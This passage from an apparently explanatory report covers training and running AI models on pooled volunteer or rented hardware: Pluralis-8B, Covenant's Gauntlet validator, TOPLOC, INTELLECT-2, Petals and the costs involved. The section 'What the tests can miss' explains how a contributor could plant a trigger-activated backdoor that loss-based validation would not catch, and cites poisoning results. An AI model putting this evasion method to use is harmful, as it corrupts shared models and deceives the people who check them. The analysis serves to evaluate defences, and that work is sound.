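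Around step 40,000 many contributors left at once, and the loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Experiments with 1 billion parameters show more clearly how much disruption the method can tolerate. Training continued well when some machines did ten times as much work as others. It slowed badly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging rounds, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. In the main run, a machine therefore shut itself down if it failed two rounds out of three. A machine that returns false results is harder to deal with than one that fails, because it can corrupt every later stage. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes stage-by-stage checks.

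The run took 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Averaged over 40 days, that is 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Roughly 22 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would match that, so three eight-chip servers could have done the run in the same time.

### How far this was volunteer computing

Members of the public took part, and 176 operators supplied machines. But Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own machines in each of the others. The table shows how the computing power was divided during a stable part of the run.

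| Stage | Layers | Machines | Rated speed, FLOP/s | Share of rated speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 from Pluralis | 4.0 × 10^15 | 39% |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 | 4 from Pluralis, about 12 from contributors | 5.3 to 5.7 × 10^15 | 19–22% |
| Last | 6 | 16 from Pluralis | 8.1 × 10^15 | 36% |

Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages averaged about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 55% of the total rated speed and contributors supplied the other 45%, equivalent to 18 H100s. The middle stages also used their cards less efficiently, partly because Pluralis gave those stages spare capacity in case contributors left.

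The averaging depended on Pluralis too. Contributors sent in their weights, but only company machines calculated the averages and returned them, so that a contributor's departure couldn't spoil a round for everyone. A company server also controlled who could join and assigned them to a stage.

The entry requirements excluded most homes. Each machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory, a 200 Mbit/s download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine needed about 186 Mbit/s of bandwidth in the worst case, with about 40 Mbit/s for signals between stages and the rest for finishing each averaging round in ten seconds. A slower schedule might allow slower connections, though in their simulations more rounds failed at 50 and 100 Mbit/s.

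Many of the contributors' machines were probably servers rather than home PCs, though this is inferred from the hardware because most operators were anonymous. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, while a gaming PC usually has between 16 and 64 GB. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s. Over the whole run, 55% of the nodes used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, but people can rent servers with those cards. By late June, the L40S, a data-centre card, had become the most common model, with 35% of the machines then taking part, while the RTX 4090's share had fallen from 32% to 9%.

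Pluralis received 3.3 million requests for the 60 places, but nearly all were repeated attempts from 612 internet addresses. It admitted 208 of those addresses at least once.

### Room to grow

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would suit the system better. They apply the square-cube argument to their compressed signal and add that the number of permitted directions may not need to grow as fast as the model's width. Their 1-billion-parameter model used 40 directions at a width of 2,048, and Pluralis-8B used about 51 at a width of 5,120. They acknowledge that two models don't establish a trend. A fixed network delay would also matter less if each machine had more computing to do between messages.

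The number of copies of each stage is harder to increase. The last stage was the slowest in the run, but Pluralis left it at 16 machines because it expected the harm from more copies drifting apart to outweigh the extra speed. A much larger pool would therefore need a model with more stages, and each extra stage adds a round trip through a trainer for every microbatch.

Training a model the size of Llama 3 70B with one layer per card and 16 copies of each layer would require 1,280 cards. If they were all RTX 4090s running at 24% of their rated speed, the average across the Pluralis-8B run, they would do about 4.9 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s and take four years to match Llama 3 70B's training compute. Finishing in five months would require about 160 copies of every layer, ten times as many as Pluralis was willing to use.

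### Keeping the whole model out of reach

Splitting a model also makes it possible to keep any participant from getting a full copy of the weights. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that large training runs cost too much for volunteers to fund as a gift, and that contributors can earn their money back only if customers have to pay the network to use the model. A participant with all the weights could offer the same model without paying the others.

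Giving each participant only one stage doesn't stop someone from collecting the whole model, because they could leave and rejoin under new names until they had every stage. The defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its output by 5 and the next divides its input by 5, so the model behaves as before. If the two stages later change the factor to 15, an old copy of the first no longer works with a new copy of the second. The real system uses random matrices instead of single numbers, and the machines discard each matrix after applying it.

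In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on perplexity, and the method added 1.6% to training time. An attacker could still try to repair a mismatched set of stages by training it further, but Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. The protection depends on no attacker controlling more than a small share of the machines.

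Pluralis-8B did not meet that condition, because Pluralis itself could have assembled the complete model at any time. The company had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their weights. The paper on the run says that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but this was true only of contributors, who were limited to the middle stages.

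## Contributors who drop out, cheat or want to be paid

Pluralis kept control of the critical parts of its 8.6-billion-parameter run. A pool that relies more on strangers has to keep running when their machines drop out, detect false work, and give people a reason to contribute hardware they could rent out instead.

### Slow and vanishing machines

When machines differ in speed, giving each an equal share of the batch wastes the fast ones' time. Suppose three machines can process 8, 3 and 1 examples per second, and the batch has 1,200 examples. If each takes 400, the fastest finishes in 50 seconds and then waits 350 seconds for the slowest. If they all keep working until the group has processed 1,200 examples, they finish together after 100 seconds, having processed 800, 300 and 100.

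Diskin and colleagues used this approach in DeDLOC, their 2021 system for training with volunteers. The total batch size stays the same whoever takes part, so each step is mathematically equivalent to a large-batch step on an ordinary cluster. If the fastest machine drops out after 50 seconds, the group loses that machine's 400 examples and the other two machines make up the difference. The step then takes 300 seconds, but neither machine has to start again.

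Internet connections vary as much as processors do. In systems built for identical machines, a single participant with low bandwidth can slow training by orders of magnitude. DeDLOC's software uses each machine's computing, upload and download speeds to calculate which division of labour would give the most training steps per hour. A machine with a good connection but no graphics card might only average other machines' gradients. The software can also leave out the gradients of a machine whose connection would delay everyone else. It recalculates the division of labour as people join and leave.

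The exchange of gradients is also fragile. If each machine has a 1% chance of failing during an exchange, an average that needs every machine would succeed 37% of the time with 100 machines and less than 1% of the time with 500. DeDLOC avoids this by averaging in small groups that change from round to round. With 100 machines in ten rows of ten, for example, each row averages its gradients, then each column averages the results, and every machine ends up with the exact average of all 100. A failed machine directly disrupts only its own group.

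Averaging gradients in smaller groups increases traffic. When 100 machines work in groups of ten over two rounds, each sends data equal to 3.6 full gradients, compared with 1.98 in a single all-reduce. If machines fail so often that they have to work in pairs, they need about seven rounds and each sends about seven gradients' worth of data.

Forty volunteers used DeDLOC to train a Bengali language model on 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once. Diskin and colleagues report results competitive with those of models trained on hundreds of data-centre chips, though the comparison somewhat favours the volunteers because the main rival model covered about a hundred languages. The volunteers' model was also tiny, with only about 18 million parameters, because it reused the same weights in every layer. A 60 Mbit/s upload could therefore handle an all-reduce of its gradient in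 about ten seconds. DeDLOC showed that real volunteers could train a model together even as devices constantly joined and left, but it didn't solve the bandwidth problem for large models.

A pool can also use a quorum rule, under which the run moves on once enough updates have arrived, without waiting for every machine. If each machine has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, all 20 machines in a pool deliver on time in only 12% of rounds. With 24 machines, at least 20 deliver on time in more than 90% of rounds.

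The Covenant-72B run used a similar approach, with a fixed training window and a cap of 20 updates per round. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more peers active than they needed, so that a spare could quickly replace one that dropped out. About 31% of the submitted updates went unused, some because they were surplus and others because they failed the run's quality checks.

### Checking an update without repeating the work

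BOINC checks a job by sending it to a second volunteer and comparing the answers. If Covenant had done this, its 20 places would have produced only ten different updates per round. The answers would also have been hard to compare, because rounding differences between processors can grow over 30 training steps. Compression makes this harder, because two honest peers with slightly different results may select different values to send. BOINC can also wait weeks for a second answer, but a training run can't start its next round until the updates have been chosen.

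Covenant's system, called Gauntlet, instead tests whether each update improves the model. A program called a validator scores the peers. Each round works as follows:

1. The validator runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether it is active and whether its copy of the model matches everyone else's.
2. For some of the peers, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the peer's update, and measures the loss again. A useful update lowers it.
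3. The validator compares the improvement on text assigned to that peer with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the peer gets a negative score.
4. The results feed into a lasting ranking of the peers, which uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.
5. The validator combines the ranking with the quick checks and selects up to 20 updates.
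6. Before averaging, the software scales the selected updates relative to their median size.

The third step is meant to catch peers that copy. Suppose an honest peer's update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.490 on its assigned text, and to 2.493 on other text. The larger gain on the assigned text is evidence that the peer trained on it. If a second peer with different assigned text submits a copy of this update, the copy should help about equally on that peer's assigned text and on other text. The gain on its assigned text would then be the smaller one about half the time, by chance, giving the peer a negative score. A single score is therefore weak evidence, so the validator needs a ranking that builds up over many rounds.

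Limiting the size of each update stops a single faulty or malicious one from overwhelming the rest. If four updates have a size of 1 and a fifth has a size of 50, the fifth almost completely determines a plain average. Scaled down to the median size of 1, it counts no more than the others.

These tests take far less computing than repeating the work. A Covenant peer trained on 11.8 million tokens per round, but the validator only needs forward passes, which take a third as much computing per token as training. If we assume, for illustration, that the validator measures the loss before and after an update on 100,000 tokens of assigned text and 100,000 of other text, it does about 1% as much computing as the peer. Testing all 24 peers this way would take about a quarter of the computing that one peer does in a round.

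### What the tests can miss

The loss test measures how well the model predicts a sample of ordinary text, so it is poor at detecting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An attacker could do all the assigned training and add examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. The validator's samples would almost never contain that phrase, so the loss would fall as usual. Comparing assigned with other text wouldn't help, because the attacker did train on the assigned text. The size limit wouldn't help either, because the update could be of normal size.

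Planting a backdoor may take few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more than the smaller ones, although they trained on much more clean text. One Covenant peer trained on 5,760 passages per round, so 250 poisoned documents could make up about 4% of its work for that round.

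That experiment used ordinary training, and poisoning a pool would probably be harder because other peers' updates would dilute the attacker's and compression would remove many small changes. But error feedback carries the removed changes into later rounds, and an attacker who stayed for weeks could repeat the poison many times. The experiment's backdoor only made models produce gibberish, so a subtler one could need a different number of documents. Slow poisoning is therefore a plausible threat, and Gauntlet's loss test is poorly suited to detect it.

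Attackers can also gain influence by joining several times, because the size limit applies to each peer and one operator may control several peers in a permissionless run. Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 peer identities a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one operator may also hold several identities at once, so the number of independent people or companies that took part may be below 70.

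### Checking generated text

The work of a machine that runs a finished model is easier to check, because the checker can use the same weights. The contributor might still cheat by substituting a smaller model, using lower precision or changing the prompt. In 2025, Prime Intellect published TOPLOC, a method for detecting such cheating.

A language model's last layer produces a long list of numbers for each token it processes. With TOPLOC, the contributor's machine picks the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens it generates and encodes them in a 258-byte proof. Storing the complete lists for the same 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes with Llama 3.1 8B. The checker then runs the finished text through the model and compares its own values with those in the proof, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

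Checking text is faster than generating it because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the contributor and the checker used different types of chip.

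TOPLOC by itself confirms that the required model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A contributor could write an answer with a smaller model, run it once through the required model and submit a valid proof. The checker can make this harder by also testing whether the required model would have been likely to choose those words. Neither test can detect a backdoor in an update to the model's weights.

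### Servers the run can't do without

Most of these protections rely on a central service. Lidin and colleagues call the Covenant peers "trustless", meaning that the run didn't depend on their honesty. But the peers had to trust the validator to score them fairly, and everyone depended on Cloudflare's storage staying online.

This design used a shared storage service because home routers and firewalls often block direct connections between strangers' computers. The service also lets peers upload at different times and lets the validator inspect updates before anyone uses them. An operator could add a second validator and a second storage provider, but the validators would then need a way to settle disagreements about which updates to accept.

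An outage does more damage to a training run than to a project like SETI@home. A volunteer's computer that already has a work unit can keep working for hours without the server. A Covenant peer trained for 20 minutes before it needed other peers' updates. It could keep training alone after that, but its copy of the model would drift away from the others.

A small project may fail when many people try to join at once, before it has a chance to grow. CrowdGPT, a pooled training project, listed eight contributors in December 2026, and its server crashed after a burst of publicity. Folding@home's surge in 2020 also came from sudden public interest. A project that hopes for a similar surge needs servers that can admit a large crowd in a few days, even though it may have only a handful of users for most of its life.

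Controlling who can join a run involves a similar trade-off. Pluralis could keep out unsuitable machines because its own server decided who joined, but contributors couldn't continue the run without the company. A permissionless run lets anyone join, so its validator has to deal with bad contributors after they arrive.

### What a graphics card can earn

Contributors pay for electricity whether or not a project pays them. The table compares renting out an RTX 4090 with donating its computing time. All the prices are round assumptions. The PC draws half a kilowatt, electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, and customers pay $0.40 an hour, of which the marketplace keeps a quarter. The wear figure assumes that 10,000 hours of heavy use reduce the card's resale value by $400.

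| Per hour of work | Rented out | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | $0.40 | none |
| Marketplace's share | −$0.10 | none |
| Electricity | −$0.09 | −$0.09 |
| Wear | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |
| Owner's gain or loss | +$0.17 | −$0.13 |
| Over 90 days, day and night | +$367 | −$281 |

Over a 90-day training run, donating a card leaves its owner about $650 worse off than renting it out around the clock. A card rented for eight hours a day earns $1.36 a day after costs. Renting would become unprofitable if electricity cost more than $0.52 per kilowatt-hour.

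Several companies already rent idle home computers from their owners. The Tom's Hardware article *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two newcomers, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, which run small open-source models on these machines. Far Labs splits a model among several computers, and Evolving Edge distributes jobs with Ray, software that data centres also use. Salad, an established competitor in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day. If every one were an RTX 4090 running continuously, they would amount to about 9,600 H100-equivalents, or 3% of one of the largest data centres of December 2025. The real figure must be lower, because the network includes weaker cards and a card can count as active without running all day.

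Even so, Salad's network has several times as many cards as Folding@home has active contributors, which suggests that modest payments can attract more hardware than an appeal to help science in a normal year. According to the article, the two newcomers would pay "something close to minimum wage" for a PC's idle time. They couldn't keep that up at ordinary rental prices, because the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, about 18 times what a customer pays for the card in the example.

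Earnings can also fall quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that owners' earnings on the Darkbloom network dropped to $1.23 a day after the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 77%. Owners who sell the output of AI models compete with the large AI companies, so when one of those companies cuts prices, home computers can earn less.

Owners take on some risk as well, because a stranger's job might contain malicious code or try to read their files. Far Labs and Evolving Edge encrypt communications and run jobs in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. Volunteers face the same risk but may trust a university more than they trust an unknown start-up's customers.

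Paying for time on home graphics cards isn't obviously cheaper than renting datacenter chips. Matching the rated speed of one H100 takes a little over six RTX 4090s, which would cost about $2.50 an hour in total at $0.40 each. H100s have rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and they have more memory and much faster links. Independent jobs on small models don't need those advantages, but training runs do, so home cards would have to be substantially cheaper than H100s to make up for the slower connections and extra checks.

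IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a newly published patent for training AI on the idle graphics cards of gaming PCs, possibly with rewards for the owners. Microsoft might act as a middleman between the owners and outside companies, but it hasn't said how it would pay anyone. It could recruit contributors much more easily than a start-up because it already reaches Windows and Xbox users. But the patent doesn't mean a product is coming, and a large customer base wouldn't make home uploads any faster.

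### Rewards in tokens

Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted the Covenant run, rewards participants with cryptocurrency tokens that it creates. On the part of the network that trained Covenant-72B, Gauntlet's scores determined the rewards. Lidin and colleagues say that the rewards encouraged new peers to join quickly when others left, and that this helped keep participation near the maximum of 20.

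If we also assume that a B200 rents for $4 an hour, a peer with eight of them has to earn $768 a day to break even, and 24.4 peers over 91 days cost about $1.7 million. The run could attract that much hardware without a single large investor because the network paid in new tokens, which peers could sell.

Payment in tokens makes the supply of computing depend on the token's price. Suppose a peer earns 10 tokens a day, worth $80 each, and pays $768 a day to rent its chips. Its $800 income covers the rent. If the token's price falls by a quarter, the peer earns $600 and loses $168 a day, so it has a strong reason to leave even if the training is going well. Many peers would face the same choice on the same day, which is a worse problem for a quorum than occasional hardware failures because spare machines don't help much if they leave too.

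Tokens also need a source of value. Covenant AI released the finished model under an open licence, so anyone can run it without paying the people who trained it. Buyers of the token therefore had to value something else, such as the network's future work or the prospect of selling at a higher price. Pluralis plans to keep the full weights from contributors so that customers have to pay the network. This would give contributors a claim on revenue, but the model would have to compete with others that customers can already use.

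Rewards also change the kind of cheating to expect. Volunteers have little to gain from sending in false results, apart from credit or mischief, so a volunteer project mostly has to catch faulty machines. A paid peer profits from any trick that raises its score for less work than honest training, and it can keep experimenting to find one. The validator's tests therefore have to withstand people who study them for money.

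### Why anyone would still donate

The volunteers whose machines would be most useful for training give up the most rental income by donating them. Rental customers want graphics cards with 24 GB of memory in computers with fast connections, while the older cards that nobody will rent mostly have too little memory to train a large model. Volunteer projects therefore have to offer owners a reason other than money to take part, or find owners who don't think a dollar or so a day is worth the trouble of renting.

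Earlier projects gave volunteers a reason to donate. Folding@home supported research on the pandemic, and the Bengali model offered speakers of the language something that larger developers had neglected. People have less reason to donate to a general-purpose chatbot when good ones are already available. They might still donate to a model that no company would build, or one they wanted to keep out of any company's control, but the cost of donating rises with every week of training.

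Some owners may prefer to trade computing time with one another. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes co/core, a project whose members run AI models for each other on their own computers, for now only Macs. It exchanges computing on the principle of "one unit in, one unit out", keeps a signed public record of every job and returns a shared pot to members. A member can contribute while asleep and use other people's machines the next day, without needing a token that outsiders want to buy. But members get back the use of existing models. To train a new one, they would have to contribute months of computing before getting anything in return.

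## Work that is easier or harder to spread: reinforcement learning, running models and simulating brains

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also need computing power to train models further on particular tasks and to run the finished models. Some of these jobs suit a pool much better than pretraining does, because the machines exchange less data or can wait longer for it.

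### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. For a maths problem, the model might write 16 solutions. A program scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, then subtracts the group's average score. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The update makes the words of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

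Only the update needs gradients and optimiser data. To generate an attempt, a machine needs the problem and a copy of the weights, which takes 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision, compared with 16 bytes per parameter for training. Machines generating attempts don't need to contact each other. They send back text, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few milliseconds. Most of the traffic goes to the machines, because they need new weights after each round of updates.

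The machines don't need each new version of the model immediately, though. In asynchronous training, they keep generating attempts with an older version while a central cluster works on the next one. A correct solution is still correct whichever version wrote it, but the current model may be more or less likely to write the same words. The training cluster can adjust for this by weighting each word by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. If the old version gave a word a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 30%, the word counts 1.5 times as much in the update. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) ignored words whose ratio fell outside the range 0.5 to 5 and discarded any attempt that had spanned more than eight versions of the model.

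### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that Prime Intellect opened to any outside contributor in 2025. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors generated solutions to maths and coding problems, validators checked that they had used the right model, and the company's own cluster updated the weights.

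Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Sending out the new 62-gigabyte weights took an average of 14 minutes. In the main experiment, enough checked attempts to fill a batch were ready 29 minutes after that, or 43 minutes after the weights started going out. The cluster took about 21 minutes to train on a batch, so generating attempts with weights from two rounds earlier was just enough to keep it busy.

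The team had first tested how much delay training could tolerate. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, training on attempts up to four rounds old improved scores as much as training on fresh ones. That model was small and its attempts were short, so the test doesn't settle how much delay a large model can tolerate.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much computing as training. This is surprising because generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, while training on it takes 6. If the cluster had trained on every attempt, generation would have needed only a third as much arithmetic as training. The ratio was higher partly because the system discarded problems on which all 16 attempts got the same score, and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones. But discarding alone would produce a ratio of 4.5 only if it removed more than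 nine in ten attempts. The figure may therefore partly reflect the capacity of the contributors' chips rather than the arithmetic they did.

Chips are inefficient at generating text because they must read all the weights from memory for each new token. An H100 can do about 295 operations for each byte it reads, according to Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), so it must generate roughly 300 texts at once to use its full arithmetic speed. It rarely has enough memory for that, because it must also store intermediate results for every text in progress.

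The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, a gain of less than one problem. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. It barely changed on the 2025 AIME and fell by about two points on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room to improve. They didn't train a comparison model of the same size in one data centre, so the run shows that pooled generation works technically, but not how it affects the model's quality.

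### Could homes generate attempts?

It would be hard to take part in a run like INTELLECT-2 from home. The weights alone would fill almost three 24 GB cards, and downloading them over a median home line would take 77 minutes, which is longer than three of the run's rounds. A home participant could skip some versions of the weights, but their attempts would then lag by close to, or more than, the four rounds that the team tested.

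*AuroraRL* (2026) sends only the changes to the weights, which can make the download much smaller because reinforcement learning usually changes weights very little. In the 16-bit format that INTELLECT-2's contributors used, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. The learning rate was 3 × 10^−7, and an optimiser such as AdamW moves a weight by roughly that much per update. After a round of eight updates, a typical weight has moved by at most a fiftieth of a step, so only about 2% of such weights would round to a new value. Sending 2% of 32 billion weights, at 6 bytes each for the value and its position, takes a little under 4 gigabytes, which a median home line could download in five minutes.

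Slow machines are another problem, especially when an attempt takes many steps, as in fixing a bug in a large program. *AuroraRL* gives each machine a time limit and reassigns any work not finished by then, much as BOINC does. *ProRL Agent* (2026), which also separates generation from training, carries unfinished attempts over to the next round so that the work already done isn't lost.

Even if these methods let many homes take part, updating the weights would still require a large cluster. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a pool with a million H100-equivalents would need a training cluster with about 220,000, not much smaller than one of the largest sites of December 2025. Somebody would also have to pretrain the model first, as Alibaba did for QwQ-32B.

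Reinforcement learning could still make pooling more useful if it takes up a growing share of developers' computing. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would go to generating attempts and synthetic training data, which are easier to divide than pretraining. This is a judgement, not a measurement of what leading companies do now.

### SYNTHETIC-2 and the return to one cluster

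Generating training data is easier still, because the model producing it doesn't change, so nobody has to send out new weights. In mid-2025, Prime Intellect asked contributors to use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to produce worked solutions that other developers could train their models on. Smaller models also attempted many of the problems to show how difficult each one was. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 chips generated four million solutions over three days.

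Most of SYNTHETIC-2's computing power came from servers. The contributors included 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, or 736 chips in all. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100. If the other 517 chips had all been RTX 4090s, the servers would still have supplied about 90% of the total rated speed. SYNTHETIC-2 drew far more chips than INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s, but INTELLECT-1 ran much longer, and SYNTHETIC-2's chips may not all have been active at once.

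Prime Intellect said in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), its launch announcement for the project, that its next step was another distributed reinforcement learning run. It planned to use what it learned for INTELLECT-3. But it then trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, on a single cluster of 512 H200s. The company gives no reason for this in its announcement, *INTELLECT-3*.

The details of the run suggest two possible reasons. Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues trained the model on existing examples in steps of 33 million tokens, spread across all 512 chips. This was ordinary training, so the chips had to exchange gradients at every step, and the cluster had 400 Gbit/s links between servers. During reinforcement learning, the machines generating attempts also paused partway through each one to load new weights, then continued from the same word. Without this,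 each round took more than twice as long. Such frequent updates are much easier to make inside one cluster.

Slow connections wouldn't have ruled out pooling the reinforcement learning stage, though. INTELLECT-3's weights are 212 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Contributors could have received them in 48 minutes at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved. That is about two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute rounds, well within its limit of being eight versions behind. On a median home line, the download would have taken more than four hours, or over ten rounds, which exceeds that limit.

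The cluster worked rather like a pool. Of the 60 servers used for reinforcement learning, 16 updated the weights and 44 generated attempts. The 44 ran independently, and their total output grew in proportion to their number. Epoch AI thinks the run's success is a step towards larger pooled runs. That is reasonable as far as the software is concerned, but a company that specialises in pooled training chose a single cluster for its larger model. At the end of 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest pooled reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI knew of.

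### Splitting one model among volunteers

Running a finished model for a user is harder to spread across volunteers' machines than generating attempts in bulk, because the user is waiting for the answer. If the model is too big for any one machine, several machines must also work together to produce each word.

Petals, a system from the BigScience research collaboration, divides a model's layers among volunteers' graphics cards. *Petals* (2022) describes how the user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold all the layers. The computer sends the prompt through this chain, as in pipeline parallelism, then chooses the next token from the result and sends that token through as well.

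Each trip through the chain carries little data. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues calculate in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) that one token in a model of GPT-3's width takes up 24 kilobytes. A 60 Mbit/s connection can send that in about three milliseconds, so bandwidth hardly matters, and Pluralis's methods for compressing signals between layers would save little time.

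The delay is the problem, because a model generates tokens one at a time. In training, a passage of 4,096 tokens can pass through the chain together, but generating it takes 4,096 trips. Prime Intellect works out the limit for two machines with a delay of 100 milliseconds between them. A token has to travel from the first to the second, and the result has to travel back:

maximum speed = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.1 seconds) = 5 tokens per second

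This limit assumes that the machines compute instantly, so faster chips can't raise it. With eight machines in the chain, it falls to 1.25 tokens per second.

Actual speeds are similar. BigScience's *Petals* website lists up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon-180B. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) reports about one token per second for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on consumer graphics cards. BigScience considers Petals fast enough for chatbots, and its speeds are close to human reading speed. But reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and at 6 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take about 28 minutes.

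Petals compares better with what someone could do alone on a single graphics card. That person could keep the model in main memory and load each layer onto the card when needed, but would have to load the whole model again for every token. For a model with 175 billion parameters, Borzunov and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 11 seconds per token, because 350 gigabytes have to move through a connection that carries 31.5 gigabytes per second. In their tests, Petals was at least ten times as fast, since sending 24 kilobytes across a continent can take less time than moving 350 gigabytes within one computer.

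Petals also has to handle volunteers who leave in the middle of an answer. Each machine stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. These results are lost if the machine shuts down, so the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each part of the chain. If a machine leaves, the user's computer sends the copy for that part to another machine with the same layers, which rebuilds the missing results without the rest of the chain having to repeat its work.

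### Whole models on separate machines

A pool with many users can serve them at the same time, so a slow chain of machines might still produce a lot of text in total, but memory limits how many texts it can write at once. Suppose one machine can hold a whole model and write 10 texts at once, adding a token to each every 20 milliseconds. It produces 500 tokens per second, and two such machines working separately produce 1,000. If the two machines split the model between them, they have room for about 20 texts, but each round of tokens takes 20 milliseconds of computing and 200 milliseconds of network delay. They produce 20 tokens every 220 milliseconds, or about 91 per second.

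Splitting the model therefore loses more than 90% of the output in this example, so a pool should do it only when the model doesn't fit on one machine. Prime Intellect (2025) followed much the same rule. For SYNTHETIC-1, an earlier dataset, it ran a complete copy of DeepSeek-R1 on each contributed server of eight H200s. In SYNTHETIC-2, such servers could again run the model alone, while servers with less memory worked in pairs. The system grouped nearby machines to keep the delay short.

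A home graphics card on its own can run only much smaller models. Prime Intellect calculates that a 24 GB card running Llama 2 7B can generate four texts of 4,096 tokens at once, while an 80 GB H100 can generate 30. Applying the same method to the speed at which each chip reads its memory gives about 230 tokens per second for an RTX 4090 and about 2,200 for an H100. Matching one H100 would therefore take almost ten RTX 4090s, rather than the six that their arithmetic speeds suggest. Newer models store less data for each text, which should narrow the gap.

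Several small models can sometimes replace a large one. Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?* summarises a talk that recommended running smaller, specialised models in parallel on spare machines and choosing among their answers. This can work well if a program can recognise a correct answer. If a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct solution. That chance falls to 2% if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Without a reliable way to check answers, the pool might return a wrong answer even when it has produced a correct one.

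Volunteers' machines are therefore well suited to tasks that small models can do, especially when nobody needs the results immediately. They can also speed up a search by trying many possibilities at once. They are much less useful for long reasoning by a model too large to fit on any one machine, because each step has to wait for the one before.

### Simulating a brain

A brain simulation would have a more extreme version of the same problem. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) examined what it would take to scan a particular brain and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. The idea is that engineers would need a detailed description of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought.

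The computing required depends on how detailed the model has to be. The table gives the roadmap's rough estimates for simulating a human brain in real time, converted into H100s at their rated 16-bit speed.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and how it affects others | 10^18 | 1,000 |
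| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 10 billion |

Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap tended to think that success would require simulating the brain at a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome. The computing power needed varies ten million-fold across that range. Folding@home's peak raw speed, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s by the native count, was about enough for the low end. A simulation with full electrophysiology would need nearly two thirds of the world's AI chips as of December 2025. Memory could also be a constraint at the low end. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, and storing 10 bytes for each would fill between 42,000 and 420,000 cards with 24 GB of memory each.

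Even with enough machines, a pool would run the simulation slowly. Suppose machines must exchange signals after every simulated millisecond, and each message takes 28 milliseconds to arrive. One simulated second then takes

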